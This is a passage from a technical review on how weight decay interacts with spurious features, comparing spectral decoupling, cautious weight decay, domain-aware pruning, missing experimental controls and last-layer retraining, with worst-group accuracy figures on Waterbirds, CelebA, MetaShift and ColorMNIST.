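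With the new penalty, each example's loss depends only on its own margin q and is lowest where λq = 1/(1 + e^q). If the network can reach that point on every example, all the margins become equal, at about 1.63 for λ = 0.1. In the two-feature example, equal margins on the majority and the minority require w_s = 0. The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that the invariant feature u predicts the label almost perfectly. If u is noisy, the network can use s or memorised details to even out the margins.

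In a small two-dimensional task, a network used only the horizontal axis to separate two classes, although both axes were informative. Weight decay, dropout and longer training didn't change this, while spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that used both axes. Neither axis was spurious, and the result shows only that weight decay failed to correct the imbalance, not that it caused it.

Cautious weight decay (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's own step is already moving it towards zero. Decay therefore never opposes the loss, and training settles only where the gradient of the original loss is zero. In the ridge example, that point is w_u = 1 and w_s = 0, so the rule would prevent the harm without any information about which feature is invariant. Setting λ to zero would also prevent it, but when u is noisy, both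 choices would give up the benefit that an L2 penalty can bring. Chen and colleagues found lower loss in language models and higher accuracy on ImageNet, but these averages are little evidence of how the method affects minority groups.

### Agreement between domains

Several training domains can show which features are unstable. They are also what the environment penalty in the two-layer product model needed, and it kept the invariant feature only if ordinary decay was weak enough. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, apply the idea to individual weights. They freeze a trained network and compute each weight's gradient g in every training domain. The weight's score is

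S = −(average of sign(g_m)·sign(g_n) over all pairs of domains m and n)

With three domains, the score S is −1 if all the gradients have the same sign and 1/3 if one differs. The method keeps a weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(ℓ − αS))), where ℓ is learned for each weight and α sets how strongly S affects the probability. With ℓ = 0 and α = 1, the probability is 73% when the signs agree and 42% when one differs.

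Agreement in sign is an imperfect measure of invariance. When training without decay has fully converged, a weight's gradients across equally weighted domains must sum to zero, so they can't all have the same sign unless they are all zero. With decay, their sum offsets the shrinkage, and agreement can mean that a larger weight would reduce the loss in every domain. The score therefore depends partly on how the original network was trained.

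On five DomainBed datasets, average accuracy in unseen domains was 65.7% for the full network and 65.9% after removing 20% or 40% of the weights. It fell to 63.8% with 60% removed and 62.2% with 80% removed. Removing 40% raised accuracy by about two points on PACS and Office-Home but lowered it by three on Terra Incognita. Sazdar and colleagues report that pruning by their score works better than pruning the smallest weights, which suggests that the domain information is useful. But pruning a finished network doesn't test whether uniform decay harmed it during training.

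### The missing control

To show that equal treatment is the problem, an experiment would have to compare equal and unequal penalties that use the same information. For group labels, this could mean training on group-balanced data with either uniform decay or an unequal penalty, with the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing settings. If the unequal penalty still did better, that would suggest uniform decay had hurt performance. If the two did equally well, the labels would explain the gain.

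ElRep doesn't use group labels in its loss, but Wen and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training, choosing the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. This kind of selection greatly helped ordinary training in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

Another useful control would shuffle the labels that mark features as causal or spurious. In the review experiment, for example, researchers could assign these labels to words at random while keeping the number of each the same. Any gain that remained would come from the total amount of penalty, not from which words were penalized more.

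Puli and colleagues' comparison of losses is closer to a fair test because they tuned weight decay for each loss. The gains from their margin-limiting losses show that models can make better use of the invariant feature even with uniform decay.

### Refitting the last layer instead

Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave weight decay unchanged and refit the last layer on balanced data. The SCER paper includes this method, and the table gives worst-group accuracy.

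| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% match | 30.9 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 73.6 |

Last-layer retraining came within 1.3 points of SCER on the three photographic datasets, including MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Retraining needs group labels only for the held-out images, while SCER needs them for every training image. Izmailov and colleagues' image sweeps showed that retraining also makes the choice of weight decay less important.

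ColorMNIST is the exception, with SCER 6.3 points ahead. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a perfect digit classifier would score about 75%. The refitted network scored lower, probably because its representation lacked some information about the digits' shapes. An unequal penalty during training could preserve that information, but group DRO could too, and it reached 73.1% without SCER's penalty.
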